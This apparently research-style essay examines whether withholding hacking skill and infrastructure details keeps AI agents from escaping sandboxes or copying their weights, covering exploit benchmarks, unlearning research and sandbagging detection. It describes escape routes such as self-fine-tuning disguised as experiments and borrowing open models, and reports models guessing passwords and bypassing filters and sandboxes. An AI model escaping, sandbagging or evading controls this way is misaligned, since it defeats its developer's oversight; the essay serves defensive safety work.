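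Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at completing exploits. One explanation is that software engineers often look for bugs but rarely need to turn a crash into control of a machine. If so, leaving hacking tasks out of training mostly affects the ability to complete exploits, which ordinary work doesn't teach. That ability matters for an escape because an agent that can only crash the software around its sandbox remains inside.

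In the previous section's invented example, an agent had a 0.015 chance of escape per attempt. If Opus 5's shortfall in complete OSS-Fuzz exploits, 4 against 13, reduced its chance of leaving the sandbox in the same proportion, the chance per attempt would fall to about 0.0046. The chance of eventual escape would fall from 3% to 0.9% if the company caught half of all failed attempts, and from 60% to 32% if it caught one in a hundred. With the smaller shortfall on ExploitBench, 99 against 132, the results would be 2.2% and 53%. So even if omitted training explained the whole difference between the models, the benefit could range from substantial to slight, depending on which test best resembles the real barrier.

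### Equal research ability

Anthropic's results suggest that leaving hacking tasks out of training did not also make Opus 5 much worse at research. If it had, the omission would be of little use to a company that wants agents to do research.

| Measure | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general capability index | 162.1 | 161.3 |
| Speeding up a low-level program, best result | 449× | 431× |
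| Speeding up language-model training, easier version | 68.5× | 69.6× |
| Speeding up language-model training, harder version | 14.19× | 8.36× |
| Training a four-legged robot, highest score | 31.3 | 29.55 |
| Compiler task, complex tests passed | 80.9% | 85.3% |
| Forecasting task, error (lower is better) | 5.68 | 4.51 |

The index combines many benchmarks into one number, on a scale that sets Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from June 2024, at 130. The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is well within the margin of error. Opus 5 did much better on the harder training task, which requires speeding up code that is already optimised, but Mythos 5 did better on the compiler and forecasting tasks. Anthropic rates the two as comparable in AI research and development.

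A model can therefore match a stronger hacker at this kind of research while being worse at writing exploits. That is encouraging for capability limitation, which only makes sense if a developer can hold back one skill without losing the other. As programming ability improves, some hacking skills evidently improve more slowly than others.

The evidence that the two models perform equally well has weaknesses. Recent models outperform the top human results on all but two of the tasks in this suite, and Anthropic no longer relies on it to judge whether a model is dangerous. Tasks that are too easy for both models may not show which is better at harder work. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scores, which much research lacks.

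A small biology experiment suggests that the models may differ on less structured projects. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind a muscle-regulating protein but not a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. One run with an early version of Opus 5 gave up on part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs, and another produced nothing. Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work. The experiment had only one run of Mythos 5 and two of Opus 5, in a different field, so it doesn't overturn the comparison, but it does make it less certain that a company could replace Mythos 5 with Opus 5 on long research projects without losing anything.

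### Hacking skill from general progress

The table is less encouraging if one compares Opus 5 with its predecessor. Anthropic withheld cyber training from both models and released them only eight weeks apart, yet Opus 5 achieved 99 full exploits on ExploitBench, up from its predecessor's 2.

On ExploitBench and the Firefox test, the increase from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was much larger than the remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Opus 5 produced about 50 times as many full exploits on ExploitBench as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 produced 1.3 times as many as Opus 5. The ratios were about 6 and 1.7 on the Firefox test, and both were about 1.4 on CyScenarioBench. If a company had judged Opus 4.8 safe because it could hardly write a browser exploit, that judgement would have been out of date by the next release.

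The jump looks less sudden in the average number of steps completed, which did not quite double. An exploit is a chain, and a model that fails at one link gets no full exploit. Suppose for illustration that a full exploit took ten independent steps, all equally hard, and that a model had a chance q of completing each. Its chance of a full exploit would be

P(full exploit) = q¹⁰.

To match the rates in the table, q must be about 0.59 for Opus 4.8, 0.87 for Opus 5 and 0.89 for Mythos 5. Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, but the calculation shows how moderate progress on each step can turn full exploits from very rare to common. It also suggests that a large difference in finished exploits may come from a small difference in skill, which a little general progress could remove.

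Weaker models seem to stop at particular steps. In an earlier account of ExploitBench, Anthropic reported that every language model tested could reach or trigger the flaws. Only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress towards controlling memory inside V8's own sandbox, and getting out of that sandbox was the next big hurdle. Tracking partial progress gives a developer earlier warning than watching only for complete exploits, which might be almost absent until a new model clears the last hurdle and then become common.

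AISI also took the view that attack skill is a by-product of general gains, based on tests of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview before Opus 5 existed. The two models came from different companies but scored about the same on its expert tasks (71.4% and 68.6%, within the margin of error). Opus 5 is more direct evidence for this view, because its developer says it left hacking tasks, the obvious alternative cause, out of training.

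The same general gains make an agent useful for research. A company can leave hacking tasks out of the training of every new model, but giving up better reasoning, better coding and greater persistence would defeat the purpose of training the model. Leaving out hacking tasks may keep an agent's hacking skill below what it could have been, but it doesn't stop that skill from rising.

### Attacks on whole networks

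An agent already working inside a company may have less use for writing a browser exploit than for moving through a badly configured network. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, and Anthropic reproduces AISI's findings in the Opus 5 card. Each range starts the agent inside the network with a goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment. The agent has to link attacks across several machines to reach that goal, using common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials.

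On these ranges the gap between Opus 5 and the Mythos models largely disappeared. Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones", an attack on a company network, in 8 of 10 attempts, which AISI considered comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview in April, it completed the same range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6, according to R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5*. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but enough to show that Opus 5 was capable of this kind of attack.

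"Doing Life" is similar but adds some basic defences, including antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one more than any earlier model, though on average it completed fewer steps than the two Mythos models.

The third range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview had finished it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 did not finish it but got further on average than Mythos 5. AISI drew no strong conclusion from this about attacks on industrial systems.

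AISI concluded that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access to them, and that the two Mythos models were about equally capable of this. An internal agent starts with access to its developer's network. A lack of exploit-writing skill would hinder the agent most when it tried to leave its sandbox. It would be less of an obstacle to reaching the weights if they were behind a misconfigured server or a reused password.

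The ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company. They are small, have no active defenders, and record suspicious actions without reacting to them. This may partly explain why AISI found the two models nearly equal, while Mythos 5 led by 47.0% to 33.7% on CyScenarioBench, where the monitoring does respond. But the tests also differ in many other ways, and Anthropic used only nine CyScenarioBench challenges.

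Some intrusions take almost no skill. During internal use, an unfinished version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic's monitoring also caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions. All such behaviour was aimed at finishing the user's task. It made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, about the same rate as for Mythos 5. Leaving out hacking tasks had no visible effect on how often the model made such attempts.

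### Why this is not a controlled experiment

To measure the effect of leaving out hacking tasks, a developer would make two copies of a partly trained model, train both on the same coding and research tasks, add security tasks for only one, and compare the results. Repeating this with models of several sizes would show whether the effect shrinks as models improve. The comparison would also show whether leaving out hacking practice makes a model a worse engineer.

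Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are not such a pair. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic has not disclosed the size or architecture of Opus 5, or its training data and methods in any detail. Thezvi suspects that size accounts for much of the difference, because larger models seem to gain more on the most complex tasks than on everyday work. Anthropic sells Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The lower price is consistent with Opus 5 being a smaller model but doesn't prove that it is.

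It is also uncertain how much security practice the Mythos models had. R&D World compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.8, which scored nearly as high on Anthropic's index of general capability (155.5 against 158.3). On the Firefox test, however, Mythos Preview produced a full exploit in 70.8% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. If Anthropic explicitly trained neither model to hack, something else must explain most of that difference. The same factor, rather than the omission of hacking tasks, might also explain much of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

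The scores therefore support the first lesson more strongly than the second. One example is enough to show that a model can become a good hacker without deliberate training, and Opus 5 is one, provided Anthropic's description of its training is accurate. Leaving the training out plausibly made Opus 5 a worse hacker than it would otherwise have been, since practice usually helps, but these results can't show by how much. Whatever the cause, models with equal research scores did differ at exploit-writing, and a company choosing between finished models could use that difference.

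### Opus 5.5 and later models

The gap had closed by 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, less than two months after Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model equals or beats Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document. Mythos 5.1 was itself better at hacking than Mythos 5, with 222 full exploits in 410 runs of ExploitBench and a full exploit in 98.0% of its Firefox trials.

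Anthropic's summary of the cyber results for Opus 5.5 does not repeat its earlier statement about leaving security tasks out of training. If Anthropic still left them out, general progress was enough to carry Opus 5.5 past Mythos 5.1 within one release. If it stopped doing so, it chose to end the limit on the Opus line. Either would be a problem for a company that wanted a lasting gap in its agents' hacking skill. General ability also rose, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the new model at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work.

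Cheaper models improved as well. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that in a test of multi-stage operations, Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of challenges, the smaller Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, and Haiku 5.5, built for quick and repetitive work, completed 3.3%. If the challenges match those in CyScenarioBench, Sonnet 5.5 was about as capable as Mythos 5, whereas Sonnet 5 had scored only 3.3%. Recent models can still be weak at such operations, as Haiku 5.5 is, but a model that small would probably be a poor substitute for Opus 5.5 in research.

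By November the Opus and Mythos lines were close on cyber tests. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reported that the two were roughly equal on Anthropic's other cyber tests.

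For customers, Anthropic now relies more on filters than on a model's lack of hacking skill. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 4.8 instead. Opus 4.8's weakness at writing exploits is therefore still useful, but only for requests that pass through the filter.

The newer models also seem less likely to try to leave a sandbox, though more likely to succeed if they try. Anthropic tested them in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by getting out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 was more likely than earlier Claude models to say it suspected a test, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour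 in real work harder to predict.

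## Removing hacking skill from training data or a finished model

A model that never practises hacking has still read about it in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. A developer can filter out the security material beforehand, or train the model normally and then try to remove what it learned. Researchers have mostly tested both approaches on other subjects, such as medicine or a foreign language, and on models far smaller than those companies use as agents. These methods can now keep a small model fairly ignorant of a subject, but it is much less certain that they would make a model that is good at programming bad at hacking.

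### Filtering documents and tokens

The simplest method drops whole documents from the training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used it at Anthropic to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They needed a classifier, a program that scores each document for harmful content, but had no labelled examples to test one on. They made some by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless science questions and a helpful-only version of it answer harmful ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of harmful content, was the most accurate of the six kinds of classifier they compared. Running it over the whole training set would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model that was nearly as accurate.

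They then trained pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair saw unfiltered data, and the other saw only documents that scored below a chosen threshold. The test was WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge with four options per question, so guessing earns 25%. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Measured from the level of guessing, the model lost a third of its advantage:

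(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

The model's scores on code, prose, mathematics and general knowledge did not drop significantly, but two thirds of the advantage remained. The classifiers' accuracy on the artificial examples was also a poor predictor of their usefulness. When Chen and colleagues added the most accurate type of classifier as a second step, the model's weapons score rose slightly. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial examples. They did not test how easily further training could restore the lost knowledge.

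A harmful passage may take up only a few lines of an otherwise useful document. For this reason, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens, the words or word fragments that a model predicts one at a time. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They labelled a sample of text using a tool that breaks another model's internal activity into recognisable features, marking the tokens that strongly activated medical features. They then trained a small classifier on those labels and ran it over the full training set.

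In their milder variant, called loss masking, the model minimises

L = − Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token xₜ, and mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still reads medical words but gets no training in predicting them. In the stricter variant, a blank marker also replaces each medical token, so the model can't read it either.

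With the stricter filter, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, but showed no noticeable decline in other subjects.

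Rathi and Radford also tested how hard it is to train medical knowledge back into a model, which the factor of 7,000 does not measure. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, a common unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to chosen text. At the largest size, the strictly filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model to recover, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much.

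Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made recovery slower still by taking one training step in the opposite direction on some of the discarded medical text after every 50 ordinary steps, which made the model worse at predicting such text. At about a billion parameters, the model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The larger amount is still only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining.

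### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

A filter does nothing about the material it misses. Selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tries to catch some of that material too. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Training then depends on how the classifier has labelled each text:

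- On text about the unwanted subject, the whole network runs, but only the reserved parameters change.
- On text that is clearly about something else, the reserved parameters are set to zero and only the others change.
- On text the classifier is unsure about, all parameters change as usual.

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero for good.

Shilov and colleagues first removed Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. An ordinary filter would have let the model learn from all of that unlabelled text. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The labelled stories had made the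 reserved part good at Spanish, so the unlabelled ones mostly changed that part too.

They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a model trained on data with biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles filtered out. Restoring it after RMU took 50 steps. Their method made training on everything else about 5 to 6% less efficient.

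### Unlearning followed by distillation

Filtering and gradient masking require a new pretraining run. Unlearning starts from a finished model, but it often hides knowledge without removing it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that knowledge can remain in a model even when its outputs barely reveal it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they later taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

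This suggested a remedy in which a new network learns from the outputs of an unlearned one and inherits none of its weights. Lee and colleagues developed a version with an adjustable cost:

1. They suppress the skill. On Korean text, the model learns to treat every possible next token as equally likely, while ordinary training on English preserves the rest.
2. They damage the suppressed weights θ by mixing in random noise N, which gives θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN.
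3. They repair the damage by distillation, training the damaged model to reproduce the suppressed model's output probabilities on ordinary text.

If α and β are both 1, none of the old weights remain and the last step trains a model from scratch. A smaller α takes less computation but makes more of the old knowledge recoverable.

Besides Korean, Lee and colleagues removed multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60 to 80% of the computation that retraining required, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. It would still be enormously expensive for a leading model. But developers already distil large models into cheaper ones, and Lee and colleagues point out that unlearning beforehand would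 add little to the cost.

### Experiments on hacking knowledge

Lee and colleagues also tested their method on Google's Gemma-2-2B, using WMDP-Cyber, the benchmark's questions about cyberattacks. The method slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. They attribute the drop to the short distillation, which used 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

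*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a model with separate removable modules for cybersecurity, virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. General code stayed in the core of the network. With modules switched off, the 800-million-parameter model predicted the core material, including code, almost as well as a model trained normally on everything. When half the training text had no labels, switching off modules also removed the unwanted subjects better than filtering the training text did. But the cybersecurity module learned from research papers, which teach a model about hacking without giving it much practice in writing exploits. Roland and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted text, so the result doesn't show whether it could still write and debug programs.

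In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the largest models in these experiments. These were finished mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. They added eight new experts to each layer, copied from those most used for hacking text relative to general text. They then trained the models with a rule like Shilov's, in which hacking text changed only the new experts and general text ran without them. The router learned to keep the two kinds of text apart. Finally, they deleted the new experts and applied a light round of RMU to what remained.

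They trained the models on another 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data to see whether the knowledge would return. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Cyber before and after that training.

| Model | Original | Removable experts, before → after | RMU alone, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 57.6% | 28.2% → 27.3% | 27.5% → 40.6% |
| Intern-S2 | 58.9% | 26.3% → 29.8% | 35.7% → 51.2% |
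| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 50.8% | 29.4% → 34.0% | 26.8% → 35.7% |

The method clearly beats RMU on two of the models but only narrowly on Gemma. Part of its success depends on the order of the steps. Jin and colleagues reattached the new experts for the extra training and then deleted them, which removed most of what the model had relearned about hacking. When they trained the stripped Qwen model without reattaching the experts, its score rose from 28.2% to 35.9%. A developer can choose the better order for its own training, but a rogue copy that trained itself would start from the stripped model. The extra training also included no material chosen to teach hacking, so it is a weak test of whether a deliberate attempt could restore the skill.

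Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, tested a defense against deliberate retraining on hacking text. Their method relies on the fact that many units in a network barely respond to training when their input is strongly negative. They briefly train a disposable copy of the model on hacking text to see which units become more active. In the original model, they then add a penalty of max(0, u − τ)² for each of those units, where u is the unit's input and τ is a negative threshold. The penalty pushes the inputs down to where later training has little effect. After 125 steps of retraining on hacking text, the sealed 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.2%, compared with 43.8% for an unprotected one. The best rival method scored 31.1%, so sealing improved little on it.

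None of these experiments measured coding ability separately after removing hacking knowledge. Jin and colleagues come closest, by testing general knowledge, science, common sense and school mathematics. Qwen3.5 lost less than two points on MMLU, but Gemma 4 fell from 71.4% to 53.6% on the mathematics problems, and the further training brought it back to 69.9%. An engineering agent needs the step-by-step reasoning used in such problems, so a developer would want to see results on real programming tasks before relying on the method.

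### Why hacking is a harder target than biology

The low scores on WMDP-Cyber may partly reflect lost engineering knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of 128 sampled questions concern harmless matters, such as which command changes a file's permissions. Suppose Qwen3.5 had kept its original accuracy on those questions and could only guess at the others. Its score would be

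(108 × 25% + 20 × 57.6%) / 128 = 30.1%.

The stripped model scored 28.2%, and later 27.3%. The sample is small, but scores below 30% may mean that the model also lost some ordinary systems knowledge. According to *SHRED* (2026), the texts researchers use for unlearning teach the answers to only about 10 to 15% of the WMDP-Cyber questions. Methods aimed at those texts lower the score by about 3 to 5 points, while RMU lowers it much further by disrupting the model's reasoning about the whole field. A large drop in the score may therefore be a bad sign for a company that wants to keep its agents useful.

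Removing a model's knowledge of one subject tends to make it worse at related subjects. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75% of the lost accuracy. The subjects closest to hacking are operating systems, networking and debugging, which make up much of an AI research engineer's job.

A filter for hacking would also have to classify bug reports, patches and discussions of memory errors that help both engineers and attackers. Shilov and colleagues cite an earlier classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. It would have removed more than 8% of the training data. A similarly cautious filter for hacking could discard a lot of the text that teaches debugging.

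Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because a capable model can work out things that were missing from its training data. Lee and colleagues' small model lost the ability to multiply but could still add, and a stronger model could multiply by adding repeatedly. Similarly, a model that understands how programs use memory might work out how to misuse it. Opus 5 became good at writing exploits without deliberate training on cybersecurity tasks, although its training data presumably included text about them. Nobody has published a test of an equally strong model that had neither practiced such tasks nor been trained on text about them.

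Filtering training data would probably be most effective against specialised techniques that ordinary engineering doesn't teach, such as known ways around a browser's memory protections. An agent would then have to rediscover them, which takes time and produces failed attempts that a monitor could notice. Filtering would be less effective at stopping agents from using reused passwords and configuration errors to move through a company network, since any competent engineer recognises those.

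The effect of later training is also uncertain. Agents gain much of their skill from reinforcement learning on long coding tasks, and none of these experiments trained a filtered model this way. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether later training would strengthen or weaken the separation between their modules.

### How a removed skill returns

A developer may accidentally restore hacking skill through further training. In Jin and colleagues' test, training the RMU-treated Qwen model on ordinary instruction data raised its score from 27.5% to 40.6%, nearly halfway back to its original score. A company that keeps training its agents would have to repeat its tests after every round of training.

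A misaligned agent might also relearn the skill on purpose. Training on 2.09 million tokens, perhaps twenty books' worth of text, undid Glarou and Jaggi's suppression of medical knowledge in a small model. This is weak evidence of how much text a leading model would need to relearn hacking. But agents that do AI research know how to fine-tune models, and some have permission to start training jobs. One of them could train a copy of itself on security texts and describe the job as an experiment. An agent without access to its own weights can't do this, so removing the skill would still hinder it in the early stages of an escape, when it needs the skill most.

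An agent can also look things up. Shilov and colleagues expect that a model trained with their method, like one trained on filtered data, could still use dangerous information that someone supplies while it works. For an agent with a web browser, that could include most published security research. Reading about a technique doesn't necessarily make a model good at it, and Rathi and Radford's filtered models almost always misused the medical terms they were given. But those models were tiny by current standards, and a leading model can learn a great deal from a manual, especially if it can test its understanding by running code.

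Finally, the agent may not need hacking skill of its own. It could run an exploit or a scanning program that someone else wrote, or it could get help from another model. The last option gets easier every few months as developers release more capable open-weight models, which anyone can download.

### Schneier's argument about open models

The security technologist Bruce Schneier thinks this trend defeats attempts at restriction altogether. Schneier's essay *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), a response to the July attack on Hugging Face, argues that an agent's performance depends on both the model and its harness, the software that directs the model. A cheaper model with a better harness can therefore match a leading one. Schneier's example is the Czech company Aisle, which used a smaller model to reproduce Mythos's results in finding vulnerabilities. The Chinese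 company Moonshot AI had also released Kimi K3, which Schneier considers a rival to the best American models and which anyone can run without restrictions. Schneier puts any lead American companies may have at a few months.

Restrictions also hinder defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic block their models from analysing attacks like this one, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, instead. Schneier concludes that controls on AI are futile and that policy should concentrate on defence.

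This is a strong argument against expecting one company's restraint to keep hacking tools away from criminals. It is a much weaker argument against limiting capabilities inside a developer, where the danger comes from a particular model that already has an account on the company's machines. That model doesn't have to break in from outside, as a criminal who downloads Kimi K3 would. The existence of Kimi K3 also doesn't make the internal model better at hacking unless it can get help from Kimi K3.

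An agent whose hacking skill has been removed might be able to get help from another model. With internet access and spare chips, it could download an open model, describe the company's network and ask how to break through its defenses. If an outside service hosted the model, the agent wouldn't need the download or the chips. A large model download would stand out less at an AI developer than at most companies, because AI researchers routinely compare their work with open models.

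Even so, borrowing a skill leaves traces that using one in the agent's own weights does not. The agent has to make a connection, run a program or pass messages to a helper, and the company can block or record each of these. In the earlier calculation, removing the skill may therefore both lower p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and raise d, the chance of catching a failed attempt.

Open models limit the benefit of removing an agent's hacking skill. If the agent can use one freely, the removal only reduces its skill to that of the best open model, which Schneier estimates is a few months behind. A developer that relies on the removal therefore has to control which models and tools its agents can reach. It should also test its internal defences against an open model that starts with an ordinary agent's account. If that model gets through, the removal protects the company only while its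 agents can't use such a model.

### Checking that the skill is gone

A poor score on a hacking test may mean only that the test was badly set up. The developer should first try hard to get a good score, using detailed instructions, worked examples, suitable tools and many attempts. The tasks should require working exploits, because a multiple-choice exam measures knowledge more than skill. But prompting can't show that the skill is gone. In the Korean experiment, a model still had knowledge of the language even though its outputs were almost identical to those of a model that had never learned it.

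A stronger check is to fine-tune a copy of the model on hacking tasks, on an isolated machine, and see how quickly it improves. Quick improvement might mean that the skill was there all along, or that the model is a fast learner. To tell these apart, the developer needs a comparison with a similar model that never had the skill. One can write

R = training needed after removal / training needed by a model that never had the skill.

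If R is far below 1, the removal was incomplete. In the Wikipedia experiment, the strictly filtered model can stand in for one that never learned biology, which gives an R of about 0.14 (50/350) for RMU and 1 (350/350) for gradient masking.

For a leading model, the comparison would require a second pretraining run, which few companies would pay for just for a test. They could instead measure R on a series of smaller models and see whether it changes with size. The comparison is also harder for hacking because any model that can program already has part of the skill. The comparison model would have to program equally well but have learned nothing specific about attacks.

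Sealing a model to slow relearning also interferes with this test, because the model may then learn slowly even if the knowledge is still in its weights. A developer that wants to seal a model should therefore measure R first.

### Sandbagging

All of this is harder if the model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on tests. Capability limitation itself gives a misaligned model a reason to do this, since a high score may lead the developer to remove the skill. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test built around this incentive. Researchers tell a model that it has answered ten questions correctly, that models with more than ten correct answers will have their capacity for sabotage removed, and that it must score low on the next question to stay in use. A real agent could learn of such a policy from company documents or published research about capability removal.

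*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Marks, Cundy and Bloom, 2025) tested whether investigators could catch a model sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to sandbag under certain conditions. A second team questioned the models, examined their internal activity and trained them further, but could not reliably tell which ones had been trained to sandbag.

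Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden ability either. Fine-tuning did, and training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance. Fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. That uncertainty matters less to a developer checking whether a skill is gone. If one demonstration is enough to make a model good at hacking, the developer can't treat the skill as absent, whether or not the model was sandbagging.

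Researchers have also looked for sandbagging in the pattern of a model's answers. Someone guessing on 400 four-option questions should get about 100 right, so a score well below 83 would suggest that the person knew the answers and was avoiding them. Psychologists use this reasoning to detect people who fake memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried it on small language models that had instructions to underperform. The models favoured particular answer positions, for example by always choosing the same letter, rather than avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found the same habit in Llama-3-8B and suggests that it could serve as a warning sign. The paper also acknowledges that a more sophisticated model could imitate the answers of an ignorant one. The method is of little use for exploit-writing,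 because a model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero, the same as a model that is unable to write one.

*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) addresses the concern that a detector that catches today's sandbagging models may also fail against a model that has adapted to it. The developer has an advantage over outside auditors because it can fine-tune the model and inspect its internal activity. Based on the 2025 results, fine-tuning on correct demonstrations is the best check available. However, those results come from models that other researchers had trained to sandbag, and a model that learned to sandbag on its own might hide its ability more deeply. Good demonstrations are also harder to write for an intrusion that takes hundreds of steps than for an exam question.

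## Keeping details of the developer's infrastructure out of the model

An agent trying to copy its own weights needs facts about its developer's network as well as hacking skill that works on any network. The developer may find the facts easier to withhold than the skill, because most of them never appear on the public web and an engineer can do a lot of good work without them.

The agent would need to know where the company stores the weights, or it would have to search for them. It would also need to know how the company's clusters and internal services connect, so it could find machines that can reach the weights, and how accounts and permissions work, so it could find accounts that can read them. Knowing the software that serves the model would help it start a second copy that runs properly and looks like the company's other jobs.

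An agent that hacks well can still fail to escape if it lacks details of the developer's infrastructure. In Palisade Research's replication tests, one Qwen model often took over the target machine but didn't find the model files. A stronger model would probably have searched better.

Any competent engineer knows that large companies keep model files in shared storage and use a scheduler to assign jobs to machines, but only insiders know what one company calls its storage system and which accounts can read it. A developer can't remove the general knowledge without making the agent a bad engineer, so in practice it can only withhold the details specific to its own systems.

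### How an agent learns about the infrastructure

An agent can learn details of its developer's infrastructure from public text, from training on the company's internal material, from documents it receives for a task, and from exploring its environment while it works.

Public text includes manuals for common cluster software, engineering blogs, job advertisements and reports on security incidents. Companies already withhold much of the detail. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic removed technical details of how it trains its models and filters their data from the public version of that report. Incidents can make more of the detail public. Kyle O'Brien of Geodesic Research, a safety organisation, points out that future models will learn from detailed accounts of the attack on Hugging Face unless developers filter those accounts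 out, though it is unclear how much they would help a misaligned model.

A developer can filter text about its own systems from the training data with little effort, because there is little of it, but it will probably miss some. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that it is hard to find every harmful document in such large datasets. It adds that filtering may prevent complex behaviours, such as helping to develop a weapon, better than simple ones. Recalling a storage address is very simple, and one overlooked document could reveal the address. Within minutes, an agent with a web browser could also find anything still online.

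Internal material reveals more about a company's infrastructure than public text does. A company might train its agents on its own code, manuals and staff discussions so that they know its tools from the start. It might also train a new model on records of earlier agents' work, which are full of file paths, machine names and error messages. The company controls this material, so leaving it out is easier than leaving out public text. An agent trained without it has to look things up, which takes time and uses some of the limited text it can consider at once.

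Attempts to keep data out of training can fail. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one of the model's criticisms was that a mechanism for excluding data from training had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A developer should therefore test the finished model for internal facts. O'Brien notes that models sometimes memorise training documents, that larger models may memorise more of them, and that a model given the opening of a memorised document will continue it word for word. A developer could try this with its own configuration files. It could also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, into every sensitive document. A model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly trained on a document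 containing it.

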